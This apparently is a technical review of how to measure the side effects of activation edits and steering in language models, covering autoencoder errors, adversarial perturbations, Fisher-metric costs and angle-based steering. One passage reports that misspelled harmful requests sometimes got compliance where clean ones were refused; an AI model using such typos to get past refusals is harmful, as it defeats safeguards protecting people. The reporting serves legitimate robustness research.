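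The end-to-end autoencoder may do well only on the quantity it was trained to minimize. It could have found an unusual route through the later layers that happens to end in the same prediction. There are signs of this: the activations stayed far from their normal values in every later layer, and retraining from a different random start produced quite different features.

Braun and colleagues therefore trained a variant that also penalizes Euclidean error in the later layers, though still not at the layer of the edit. It kept most of the benefit, raising the loss by 0.124 at layer 6 with 36.8 active features. Its errors were larger than the standard autoencoder's at layer 6 but extremely similar in later layers, so the extra length mostly disappeared. That is hard to attribute to the network reaching its output by an unusual route, and it shows how much an edit's length can depend on the layer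 where it is measured.

The small effect of errors from end-to-end autoencoders doesn't extend to larger edits in the same direction. Lee and Heimersheim scaled each autoencoder's errors to lengths of up to 101, at a layer where two real activations are about 82 apart on average. Errors from standard autoencoders had much the same effect as covariance-matched noise at every length. The KL divergence for end-to-end errors stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply.

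Lee and Heimersheim also expected end-to-end training to find dictionary directions that strongly influence the output, but at roughly 30 active features, those directions had the weakest influence of the three types. They suggest this is because the directions are more isotropic, which fits Braun and colleagues' finding that end-to-end features overlap much less with their nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Lee and Heimersheim caution that comparing at equal sparsity may be unfair, because end-to-end autoencoders preserve more of the model's performance at a given sparsity.

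End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long in Braun and colleagues' experiments, but most of that extra time may be unnecessary. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained autoencoders mostly in the standard way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This removed 20% to 50% of the added loss. Other light corrections, such as small adapters, removed about as much, and combining them gave no further improvement. Karvonen takes this as a sign that they all fix the same simple source of error. Results on tests of the features were mixed, so a reconstruction that disturbs the output less doesn't necessarily come from a more useful dictionary.

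Euclidean length is still a reasonable guide for comparing edits of the same kind at different sizes, but a much poorer one for comparing different kinds of edit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found a clean power law between squared error and KL divergence when only the size of the autoencoder varied and the number of active features stayed fixed. This would follow from the formula for expected disruption if larger autoencoders make shorter errors with roughly the same mix of directions, because S then keeps its shape and the disruption depends on ε alone. But when the same paper compared its autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, with earlier designs, they improved more on the output measures than on squared error.

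## What do adversarial perturbations show about small edits?

Researchers who study adversarial examples deliberately look for changes that disrupt a model, which autoencoder errors do by accident. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a slight change that people barely notice but that makes a network give a wrong answer.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign it a chosen label. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changes averaging about 0.0065 per pixel were enough to make AlexNet, an image classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the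 digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

This adversarial perturbation is the norm-minimal edit to an image. It changed the classifier's label to "ostrich" without making the photograph look any more like an ostrich. A norm-minimal activation edit could likewise raise a probe's score without making the model express the concept.

### How small changes add up

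Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that even a linear model can have adversarial examples, which researchers had earlier attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Suppose a model's score is wᵀx, where x has n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This increase grows with n, although no coordinate moves by more than ε.

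For example, a score might have 10,000 weights that are each 1 or −1. Moving every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 100, but the change has a Euclidean length of only 1. If the sign of each move is chosen at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 1.

A method based on this linear picture perturbed handwritten digits so that a trained linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of them and a trained nonlinear network misclassified 89.4%. Training the nonlinear network on randomly perturbed digits left its error on adversarial examples between 86% and 90%, while training it on adversarial examples cut that error to 17.9%.

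The pullback Fisher metric G extends the comparison between random and worst-case changes to any small edit. A random step of length 1 has an average cost of tr(G)/(2d), as in the previous section. The worst step of that length costs λ₁/2, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G. The ratio of worst to average is

dλ₁/tr(G).

The quantity tr(G)/λ₁ is a rough count of the sensitive directions. If it is 8, which is in line with the low effective ranks reported for 8-billion-parameter models, and d is 4,096, the worst edit is 4,096/8 = 512 times as disruptive as the average edit of the same length. A random edit would have to be √512, or about 23, times as long as the worst one to be equally disruptive. With only one sensitive direction, as for a linear score, it would have to be √4,096 = 64 times as long.

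These figures depend on the quadratic formula, which holds for small enough edits. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the formula with measured KL divergence in 11 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for changes large enough to alter a label. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that alters the label. The same holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundaries between their classes are nearly flat. If the change is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest one that alters the label is about √(d/m) times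 as long as the shortest overall. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it is therefore about ten times as long. Confining edits to a small subspace gives limited protection if the search within it favors sensitive directions.

### Attacks and detectors based on the Fisher metric

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, looked for the change to an image, of a given length, that produces the largest KL divergence in a classifier's output. That change points along the top eigenvector of the Fisher matrix for the pixels, which is G with an image in place of an activation. Earlier attacks followed the gradient of the loss.

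The Fisher attack needed slightly shorter changes. The average length of the shortest successful change fell from 2.11 to 1.80 on handwritten digits, from 1.11 to 1.06 on small photographs and from 0.48 to 0.47 on large ones. The small gain makes sense, at least on the first two datasets, which have ten classes. With ten classes, G has at most nine eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, and the loss gradient is always a combination of them, so following the gradient of an output score already leads in a direction to which the output is sensitive.

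Across 800 images, the perturbation length needed to fool the network fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Adversarial examples tended to have larger eigenvalues than ordinary images, so Zhao and colleagues trained a detector on the top 20. It ranked an adversarial image above a normal or noisy one between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on the attack and dataset. In a ten-class problem, at most nine of those eigenvalues can be nonzero, so the others could add only numerical error. The detector may also be picking up uncertainty, since λ₁ is usually larger when a prediction is less confident. None of the tested attacks was designed to keep the eigenvalues low.

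For text classifiers, *Geometry matters* (2020) found that λ₁ correlated with how easily word substitutions changed the label of a restaurant or business review.

A model's sensitivity can change with training. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, trained image classifiers on steps along the top eigenvector. On one standard dataset, the median λ₁ was 0.029, compared with 0.144 after PGD, a common form of adversarial training. Accuracy under a strong attack was also higher, at 70.5% compared with 62.4%. But λ₁ was not a reliable guide to robustness across methods. TRADES, which penalizes KL divergence during training, had a median λ₁ of 0.301, about twice that of PGD, but its accuracy under attack was slightly higher, at 64.9%. λ₁ describes the effect of very small steps, so it need not predict the effect of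 the finite steps that successful attacks take.

### Evidence from activations

Most research on adversarial perturbations changes inputs, but some changes activations. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training. In networks with no upper limit on activations, training made the activations very large, so perturbations of a fixed size mattered less. An edit of a given Euclidean length can therefore become less disruptive just because the activations around it have grown.

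Editing a small part of a language model's activations can control a long stretch of text. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) found that edits at a single token position could dictate more than 100 subsequent tokens in the two largest Pythia models tested, which have 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The number of tokens controlled grew in proportion to the number of coordinates edited, at roughly 15 to 25 coordinates per token. The edits changed few coordinates, but Fort did not limit their Euclidean length, so the result is not evidence about short edits.

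*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compares edits of equal length on multiple-choice questions that a Qwen model gets wrong after rewording. Moving the output of one attention component in the direction from the reworded version to the original repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random edits of the same length repaired none in 148 attempts, and edits taken from other questions with the same correct answer letter repaired 10 in 148. Edits of the same length therefore had very different effects depending on their direction, but the large effect came from the edit that corrected the model's answers.

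### From worst cases to steering

Adversarial examples refute the claim that a short edit must be harmless, but they don't show that the short edits used in steering are harmful, because attacks and steering edits have different standards of success. An attacker wants a large change in the output from an edit of a given length. Someone steering a model wants a particular change with as little else as possible, so a steering edit should be judged by how much unintended change it causes per unit of intended effect.

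The least disruptive edit that reaches a target can still lie along the direction that is most disruptive per unit of length. If the concept score in the three-token model has the gradient (1, 0), the norm-minimal edit runs along the first axis, which is that direction. It is also the Fisher edit, so no other small edit reaches the target with less disruption.

In a classifier with two classes, setting the log ratio of the two probabilities to a target fixes both probabilities. Every edit that reaches the target therefore has the same effect on the output, however sensitive its direction, and none has an off-target effect. Attacks on classifiers with more classes could have off-target effects, but researchers usually measure success by whether the top label changes, which doesn't capture those effects.

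Steering vectors also differ from attacks in how researchers find them. An attack searches for directions that strongly affect the output, whereas a difference of means uses only the activations and doesn't favor such directions. A difference of means may still disrupt the output more than isotropic noise does, as ordinary differences between activations do. A norm-minimal edit for a score defined on the output is closer to an attack because it follows the gradient of an output quantity. The large change it produces may be mostly intended, but measuring the unintended part requires a matched comparison.

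### Large changes that matter little

Large changes can also leave the output unchanged. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that they could run backwards, from its final representation to an image. The classifier uses 1,000 coordinates of that representation as logits and ignores the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored coordinates of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked mostly like the second but received exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. They also searched for such images on an ordinary classifier, ResNet-152, and found approximate matches.

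Jacobsen and colleagues regard this as a failure because the classifier ignores changes that ought to alter its answer. It is a reason for caution about output-based costs as well as Euclidean ones, since a change that leaves the output distribution untouched has zero output-based cost even when it replaces the content of the image. These images are as carefully constructed as adversarial examples, so they don't show what a typical long edit does.

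The same problem affects norm balls, the sets of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Researchers often use them to define which inputs a classifier should treat as equivalent. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, argue that norm balls are too narrow to represent real-world changes. Different lighting, for example, can alter nearly every pixel of a photograph without altering what it shows. They instead learn the set of acceptable changes from pairs of original and altered images.

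Norm balls can also be too permissive, because some small changes alter the correct answer. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist all changes within a norm ball were more likely to miss such changes than undefended classifiers.

Typing errors are a more ordinary example in language models. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a single wrong letter rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, in three models from different developers. The norm hardly changed, so the activation moved a Euclidean distance of about 73% to 94% of its own length. The rotation was mostly local, and about ten tokens later it had fallen below 15% of its original size.

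The models' responses changed more than the paper's summary implies by calling them substantively unchanged. David and colleagues compared responses to clean and misspelled prompts, using another language model as the judge. The models understood the request in the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%. With a few typing errors per prompt, equivalence ranged from 82% to 96% across models and types of request. With an error in every second word, it ranged from 50% to 76%. Among the harmful requests, 27 of 294 pairs differed in whether the model refused, and in 15 of those the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the misspelled one.

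These tests didn't measure KL divergence or use the single errors for which the paper reports rotations of 43 to 56 degrees. They show that large rotations often accompany modest changes in behavior, but not how much change a given rotation causes. In one example, misspelling France as "Crance" in a question about its capital rotated the activation at the end of the message by 44 degrees. The model still answered Paris, but first pointed out that the user probably meant France. The rotation may therefore have carried information that the model used.

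A model is also more likely to tolerate a typo than an arbitrary activation edit of the same angle, because the surrounding words help it recover the meaning and misspellings are common in training text. A steering edit that rotates an activation by 50 degrees may have neither advantage, particularly if it does so at every position.

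## Is relative length or angle a better measure than absolute length?

An edit of length 10 is half as long as an activation with a norm of 20, but a sixteenth as long as one with a norm of 160. If the edit is perpendicular to both activations, it turns the first by 27 degrees and the second by less than 4. Many researchers therefore replace Euclidean length with relative length (the edit's length divided by the activation's norm) or with the angle between the original and edited activations. Normalization partly supports both measures, because each block's input depends on the activation's direction but not its size.

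### Activations grow with depth

Norms can differ this much within a single model. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model, a rate that multiplies the norm by about eight over 47 layers. The norm grows similarly in many other models, but it follows a different pattern for the first token of a text, and in some EleutherAI models it falls over some of the layers.

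Normalization probably explains much of this growth. To remove a vector v from the residual stream, a layer would have to add −v at the right scale, but its input is a normalized copy that no longer contains the scale. Later layers can more easily outweigh old information by writing slightly larger vectors. In GPT2-XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention blocks' outputs. This shows how some of the growth arises, but we can still only guess why training favors it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) suggests that the growth acts as a code for depth, because the learned scales of RMSNorm vary systematically between the layers of LLaMA-2 7B. The same pattern would appear if the scales only drove the growth, so it is weak evidence for a code.

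The amount of growth depends on the model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyzed. Some newer architectures are designed to limit this growth, for example by normalizing each block's output before adding it to the residual stream.

The edit lengths that steer well seem to grow with the activation's norm. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect by adding vectors of varying length. They searched all layers and a range of lengths for the setting that most often produced the target form without degenerate text. Llama-3.1-8B needed edits of length 5 to 25, while Qwen-2.5-7B, whose activations are generally larger, needed 100 to 250. In both models the best length tended to grow with depth. The activation's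 component along the original tense or aspect grew at a similar rate, so deeper edits had to counteract a larger component. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that large fixed strengths did the most damage in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B.

For this reason, Xenos and colleagues set an edit's strength as a fraction of each activation's norm, and Raj reports it as a fraction of the average norm at the layer. The two fractions are nearly equal if norms vary little between tokens.

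Relative length makes edit strengths easier to compare, but edits of equal relative length aren't always equally disruptive. In Raj's experiments, the rise in loss on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative length. However, the layers chosen within each model lie close together, so absolute length would rank most of the same edits in the same order. A more informative experiment by Raj fixed the relative length at 0.2, steered one behavior at a time at seven depths, and measured how much the scores for the other six behaviors moved. They moved by an average of 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, two to six times as much as at the other six depths, where the average was between 0.006 and 0.016.

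Scaling by the norm can also work poorly near the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) multiplied its steering strengths by the norm at each layer and tested the same range of relative strengths in two models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, which made the edits 2.5 times as long, and the steered text became incoherent. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the range was too weak for most features at 86% of the depth, which needed strengths above the highest one tested.

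### What normalization does to scale

Just before the final normalization, the argument for relative length is exact. Multiplying the activation h by a positive number c doesn't change the output of a final RMSNorm. Adding cδ to ch gives c(h + δ), so the prediction is the same as after adding δ to h. For given directions of h and δ, the effect therefore depends only on the ratio of their lengths. Accordingly, multiplying h by c divides G by c².

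Earlier in the stack the argument is only approximate. A block turns the activation h into

h + F(Norm(h)),

where F stands for the block's computation. Doubling h leaves F(Norm(h)) unchanged, so the block's output now counts for half as much against what was already there. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the next block adds (2, −1). The result, (5, 3), lies 22 degrees from the original direction. If an edit first doubles the activation to (6, 8), the block still adds (2, −1), and the result, (8, 7), lies only 12 degrees away. Enlarging an activation protects its contents from later layers, and shrinking it lets later layers overwrite more of them.

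*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) says that the size of the residual stream makes almost no difference in the forward pass. This is true for the input to a single block, but not for the sum passed to later blocks. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) places more emphasis on the sum, noting that the same update can substantially rotate a small activation but barely affect a large one.

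Normalization also limits how much a very long edit can do. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final activation after adding αv as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is everything the later layers add, and proves that R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. For very large α, the sum points almost exactly along v, and the final normalization removes its length, so the prediction at that position depends on v and very little on the prompt. Doubling α then doubles the edit's absolute and relative length but changes the prediction almost not at all. The angle between the original and edited activations also levels off, which makes angle the better measure of very strong edits.

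### Rotation against rescaling at equal length

If an activation's direction matters more than its size, rotating it should do more damage than rescaling it by an edit of the same Euclidean length. For example, multiplying an activation with a norm of 20 by 0.75 or 1.25 moves it a distance of 5, and so does rotating it by about 14 degrees. In general, rotating an activation h by an angle θ moves it by 2‖h‖sin(θ/2), and multiplying it by a positive factor a moves it by |1 − a|‖h‖.

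Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, used these formulas to match the two kinds of edit in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. They either rotated activations towards random perpendicular directions or rescaled them, choosing at random between enlarging and shrinking. They edited every token position in layers 8 to 15, where activation norms are typically 15 to 25. The unedited model's loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences was 4.11.

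| Displacement per edit | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

The small displacements are the most informative. At displacements of 10 and above, the total loss after rotation exceeds 11. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would do slightly better, at 10.8, so these rows compare two ways of breaking the model. In the last row, some of the rescaling edits would also have been 180-degree rotations, because shrinking an activation of norm 15 by a distance of 20 takes it past zero and reverses its direction.

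Rotation and rescaling displaced the activations by the same distance only at the first edit. With steps of 5 at each layer, the rotated activations were 35.9 from their original values by layer 15, and the rescaled ones 12.7. At the final layer, the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. The ratios therefore reflect both the model's sensitivity to one edit and the way eight successive edits build up. Even so, a factor of 43 is hard to reconcile with the idea that Euclidean length measures disruption.

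Rotation disrupted subject–verb agreement less than rescaling did, the opposite of their ranking by loss. Vardhan and Teja checked whether the model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than versions with the wrong verb form, across 200 pairs. The unedited model got 89.5% right. At a displacement of 5, accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points after rescaling but only 1.6 points after rotation. At 10, it fell by 33.5 points after rescaling and 12.4 after rotation.

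Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, which agreement depends on. But they found a correlation of only 0.14 between the two, which accounts for about 2% of the variation and seems too weak to explain a drop of 20 points. When they restored the original attention outputs during the edited run, they recovered 28% of the loss from rotation and 15% of the loss from rescaling. Restoring the outputs of the normalization steps recovered 14% and 30%, respectively. Normalization matters for rescaling, even though it removes changes in scale, because rescaling changes the proportions in which the activation mixes with later blocks' outputs, and so changes the inputs to the blocks after that.

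The results varied between models. At a displacement of 2, rotation increased the loss 57 times as much as rescaling did in Pythia-1.4B and 33 times as much in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, rescaling increased the loss about five times as much as rotation did. Vardhan and Teja think this is probably because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, while the other models use the standard LayerNorm. One model isn't enough to establish that, because TinyLlama differs from the others in many ways, and both kinds of normalization remove the activation's scale. A displacement of 2 may also be a much larger fraction of the activation's norm in one model than in another.

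Evidence from larger models suggests that RMSNorm is not the cause. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested ten instruction-tuned models from families that use it, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Guda set aside the few directions most closely tied to the predicted token and to differences between prompts, then edited the rest of the activation at an early layer. Halving that remainder caused an average KL divergence of 0.047 nats. Shuffling its coordinates and flipping signs at random, which keeps its norm but destroys its direction, caused 2.85 nats, about 60 times as much. Halving left 39% of generated outputs unchanged, while shuffling left 6% unchanged.

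These two edits differ in length. The shuffled vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so it lies about 1.41 times the original's norm away, compared with 0.5 times for halving. Under the quadratic formula, the extra length accounts for a factor of 8 and leaves a factor of about 7.5 for direction, although the formula isn't reliable for edits this large. Direction probably matters more than size for the next token in most current models, but by less than the factor of 60 suggests.

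### Steering by angle

Angular methods steer by rotating activations and leaving their norms alone. Many use spherical interpolation, which moves a vector along the shortest arc towards a target direction. For unit vectors u and v separated by an angle Ω, the point a fraction s of the way along is

cos(sΩ)·u + sin(sΩ)·e,

where e is the unit vector perpendicular to u in the plane of u and v, on v's side. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that this point has norm 1 and lies at an angle of exactly sΩ from u. Halfway from (1, 0) to (0, 1), for example, it gives (0.71, 0.71), while the ordinary average, (0.5, 0.5), has a norm of only 0.71. A steering method divides the activation by its norm, moves it along the arc and multiplies the result by the original norm.

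*Angular Steering* (2025) instead chooses a fixed plane that contains the steering direction. It splits the activation into a part inside the plane and a part perpendicular to it, rotates the in-plane part to a chosen angle and adds the perpendicular part back unchanged. *Selective Steering* (2026) builds on this method and applies it only at selected layers.

*Angular Steering* argues that confining the change to a two-dimensional plane minimizes interference with other features. Adding a vector is no worse in this respect, since it changes the activation in only one dimension. A change within the plane can also still have a large effect if the plane contains one of the few highly sensitive directions.

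A better argument for angular methods is that activations encode concepts in their direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For sentiment in short film reviews, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 92.5% accurate when trained on the full activation, 92.4% when trained on the activation divided by its norm, and 53.4% when trained on the norm alone. Across models and datasets, removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and probes trained on the norm alone were between 45% and 58% accurate, close to guessing.

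So rotation alone can change these concepts. But the norm may still have other functions, and an edit that preserves it may not have fewer side effects.

### How constant are norms?

Angular methods also rely on the observation that norms vary little within a layer. If that is true, an edit that changes the norm takes the activation outside its usual range. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured the norm at the last token of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 2.5% and 7.3% in four models. The paper therefore treats each layer's activations as points on a sphere.

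Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms more widely, on ten collections of text and at several token positions. The average norms three quarters of the way through each model were as follows.

| Model | Last token of the prompt | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 479% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |
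| Llama-3.1-8B, not instruction-tuned | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126% |

The two papers agree where they overlap. On TruthfulQA, Aparin and Gaintseva found 6.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The papers reach different conclusions because Aparin and Gaintseva also looked at other token positions and included Gemma, which normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The large figures for all prompt tokens come mostly from the first token, whose norm in Llama and Qwen models can be far larger than those of the other tokens.

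Guda reports that norms concentrate tightly in all 18 models tested, including Gemma models. The choice of prompts may explain some of the disagreement with Aparin and Gaintseva. Guda used sets of structured prompts, while their figure for Gemma ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

A sphere is therefore a reasonable approximation of where activations lie for the last prompt token and for generated text in several instruction-tuned models, but not for transformers in general. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may not hold for all architectures or layers. Angular methods don't strictly need it, since they preserve each token's own norm. But where norms vary by half their average, a 10% change in norm is not unusual, so there is less reason to forbid it.

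### Does preserving the norm reduce damage?

To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva compared edits that produce the same direction but different norms. They used a difference of means as the steering direction and edited every position at 75% of the model's depth. Each edit brought the cosine between the activation and the steering direction to a target γ. Matched addition adds the multiple of the steering vector that brings each token's cosine to γ. Spherical steering produces the same direction, then restores the original norm.

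If a token's activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, matched addition multiplies its norm by 1/√(1 − γ²), a 5% increase for γ = 0.3 and a 40% increase for γ = 0.7. Spherical steering keeps the norm fixed by shrinking the rest of the activation, to 95% of its size for γ = 0.3 and 71% for γ = 0.7.

At high γ, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than matched addition did, and it lowered MMLU accuracy more. To isolate the effect of the norm, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the output of spherical steering by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The next table compares the original norm with a 20% larger one, averaged over models and datasets. Perplexity is relative to the unedited model, and task gain is the percentage-point improvement in the targeted behavior.

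| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Task gain, original norm | Task gain, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The larger norm gave the lowest perplexity in every fold at γ = 0.7, so strictly preserving the norm was not the most stable choice. But γ = 0.7 is too strong to be useful, because perplexity is more than 80 times its normal value whichever norm is used, and the task gain is smaller than at γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its benefit, the norm makes almost no difference. These results are a good reason not to treat norm preservation as a rule, but they don't give a strong reason to enlarge activations in practice.

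Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm reflects a token's capacity to hold information, and that a strong edit needs extra room for the concept. Normalization offers a more specific explanation. Enlarging the edited activation doesn't change the next block's input, because the block normalizes it first, but it makes the block's output a smaller part of the sum when the two are added. If later layers respond badly to an activation that has turned far from its usual direction, a larger norm reduces the effect of their response. If this explanation is right, a larger norm should not help when the edit is made just before the final normalization, which would be easy to test.

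Other comparisons in the same paper also show that preserving the norm is not enough. Adding a fixed vector and then restoring the original norm gave nearly the same results as adding the vector alone. Rotating every token by a fixed angle, which also preserves the norm, gave much higher perplexity at large strengths, even when Aparin and Gaintseva matched the average cosine. How far each method turns individual tokens seems to matter more than whether it restores the norm.

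Dalili and colleagues' steering results also suggest that preserving the norm doesn't by itself make an edit less disruptive. In Qwen2.5-7B, a norm-preserving method called SphericalSteer reduced a toxicity score from 0.194 to 0.129 but raised perplexity from 22 to 68. Contrastive Activation Addition, which doesn't preserve the norm, reduced toxicity to 0.119 with a perplexity of 28. Dalili and colleagues' own method, which restores the norm, did better than both, with a toxicity of 0.114 and a perplexity of 24. The two norm-preserving methods differ mainly in their steering directions and in how strongly they steer each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the spherical geometry of Dalili and colleagues' method with Euclidean geometry reduced its performance, so spherical geometry may still help when the steering directions are well chosen.

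### What an angle leaves out

For a small edit δ, the squared angle in radians is approximately δᵀMδ, with

M = (I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²)/‖h‖².

This matrix gives no weight to changes along h and equal weight to changes in every other direction. For relative length, M is I/‖h‖², which weights all directions equally. In Llama-3-8B, angle therefore differs from relative length in how it treats one direction out of 4,096. Angle accounts for normalization making the model less sensitive to changes along h, but it weights the other 4,095 directions equally, although G weights them very differently. Fixing the norm doesn't require equal weights. COAST, from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), restores the norm but penalizes some directions more than others.

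An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva shows that edits of the same angle can disrupt a model by different amounts. After spherical steering, they rotated the part of the activation perpendicular to the steering vector by another 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. This left the norm and the cosine with the steering vector unchanged, and the edited activation ended up at the same angle and Euclidean distance from the original whichever direction they rotated it in. Rotating it in random directions raised perplexity by 15% or 21%, depending on the sign of the rotation, while rotating it in the directions along which activations vary most raised perplexity by 43% or 32%. Each figure averages only two combinations of model and dataset, so the sizes are rough. The results fit the earlier finding that noise with the covariance of real activations is more disruptive than isotropic noise.

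A single wrong letter can turn an activation by 43 to 56 degrees, as the previous section described, and models usually cope with a few such errors in a prompt. Steering with γ = 0.7 multiplied perplexity by about 150, although it turns an activation that starts out perpendicular to the steering vector by only 44 degrees. Steering at every position is a much bigger intervention than a few misspelled words, so the comparison doesn't isolate direction, but it shows that the angle alone is a poor guide to the effect on the output.

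Angles have another weakness when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the others equal to 1 or −1. Two such activations have a cosine of about 0.91 even if their 999 small coordinates are unrelated. If most of the information is in the small coordinates, reversing the sign of all 999 destroys it but turns the activation by only 35 degrees, a cosine of 0.82. Relative length has the same problem, because the large coordinate accounts for most of the norm.

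Trained language models do contain coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call them rogue dimensions and argue that they obscure the quality of a model's representations. A large coordinate doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output, because the learned scales in each normalization can shrink it before a block uses it. Cosine similarity between the stored activations doesn't account for those scales.

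## Do edits chosen by output-based cost cause fewer side effects in tests?

The Fisher edit distinguishes the few directions that strongly affect the output from the many that barely do, which Euclidean length and angle cannot do. It should therefore disturb the output less than the shortest edit that reaches the same target. Park and colleagues tested this by editing the final activation with a method called dual steering, and Wang and colleagues tested it by editing earlier layers with one called FishBack. In both sets of experiments, the output-based edits usually caused less off-target change. But FishBack's median advantage over the shortest edit was 1.3 to 2.5 times, while the formula in an earlier section allows advantages in the millions.

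### Dual steering

Euclidean steering adds a multiple of the probe β to the final activation λ. Dual steering adds it to w̄, the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction:

w̄(new) = w̄(old) + tβ.

It then moves λ to an activation that produces this new average. In information geometry, λ and w̄ are called dual coordinates because each specifies the same next-token distribution.

As described earlier, the activation with the lowest KL divergence for a given probe score satisfies this equation. The second half of Park and colleagues' theorem is about off-target change, and it needs two conditions:

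- The probe score alone must determine the probability of the concept.
- The distribution must factorize, which means that every word pair divides its probability in the same proportion. If "runs" has 80% of the combined probability of "run" and "runs", then "walks" must have 80% of the combined probability of "walk" and "walks".

The distribution must factorize at the starting activation and at every activation with the target score. The total KL then splits into the on-target and off-target parts described earlier, so the edit with the lowest total also has the lowest off-target part.

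In the four-token model from the first two sections, the probe (1, 1) is the unembedding vector of "runs" minus that of "run". The table compares the two methods when "runs" has to reach 80% of the combined probability of the two tokens.

| | No edit | Euclidean steering | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | (0, 0) | (1.59, 1.59) | (3.29, −0.12) |
| Length | 0 | 2.25 | 3.30 |
| run, runs | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.55 |
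| and, quickly | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.06 | 0.20, 0.11 |
| Total probability of the pair | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
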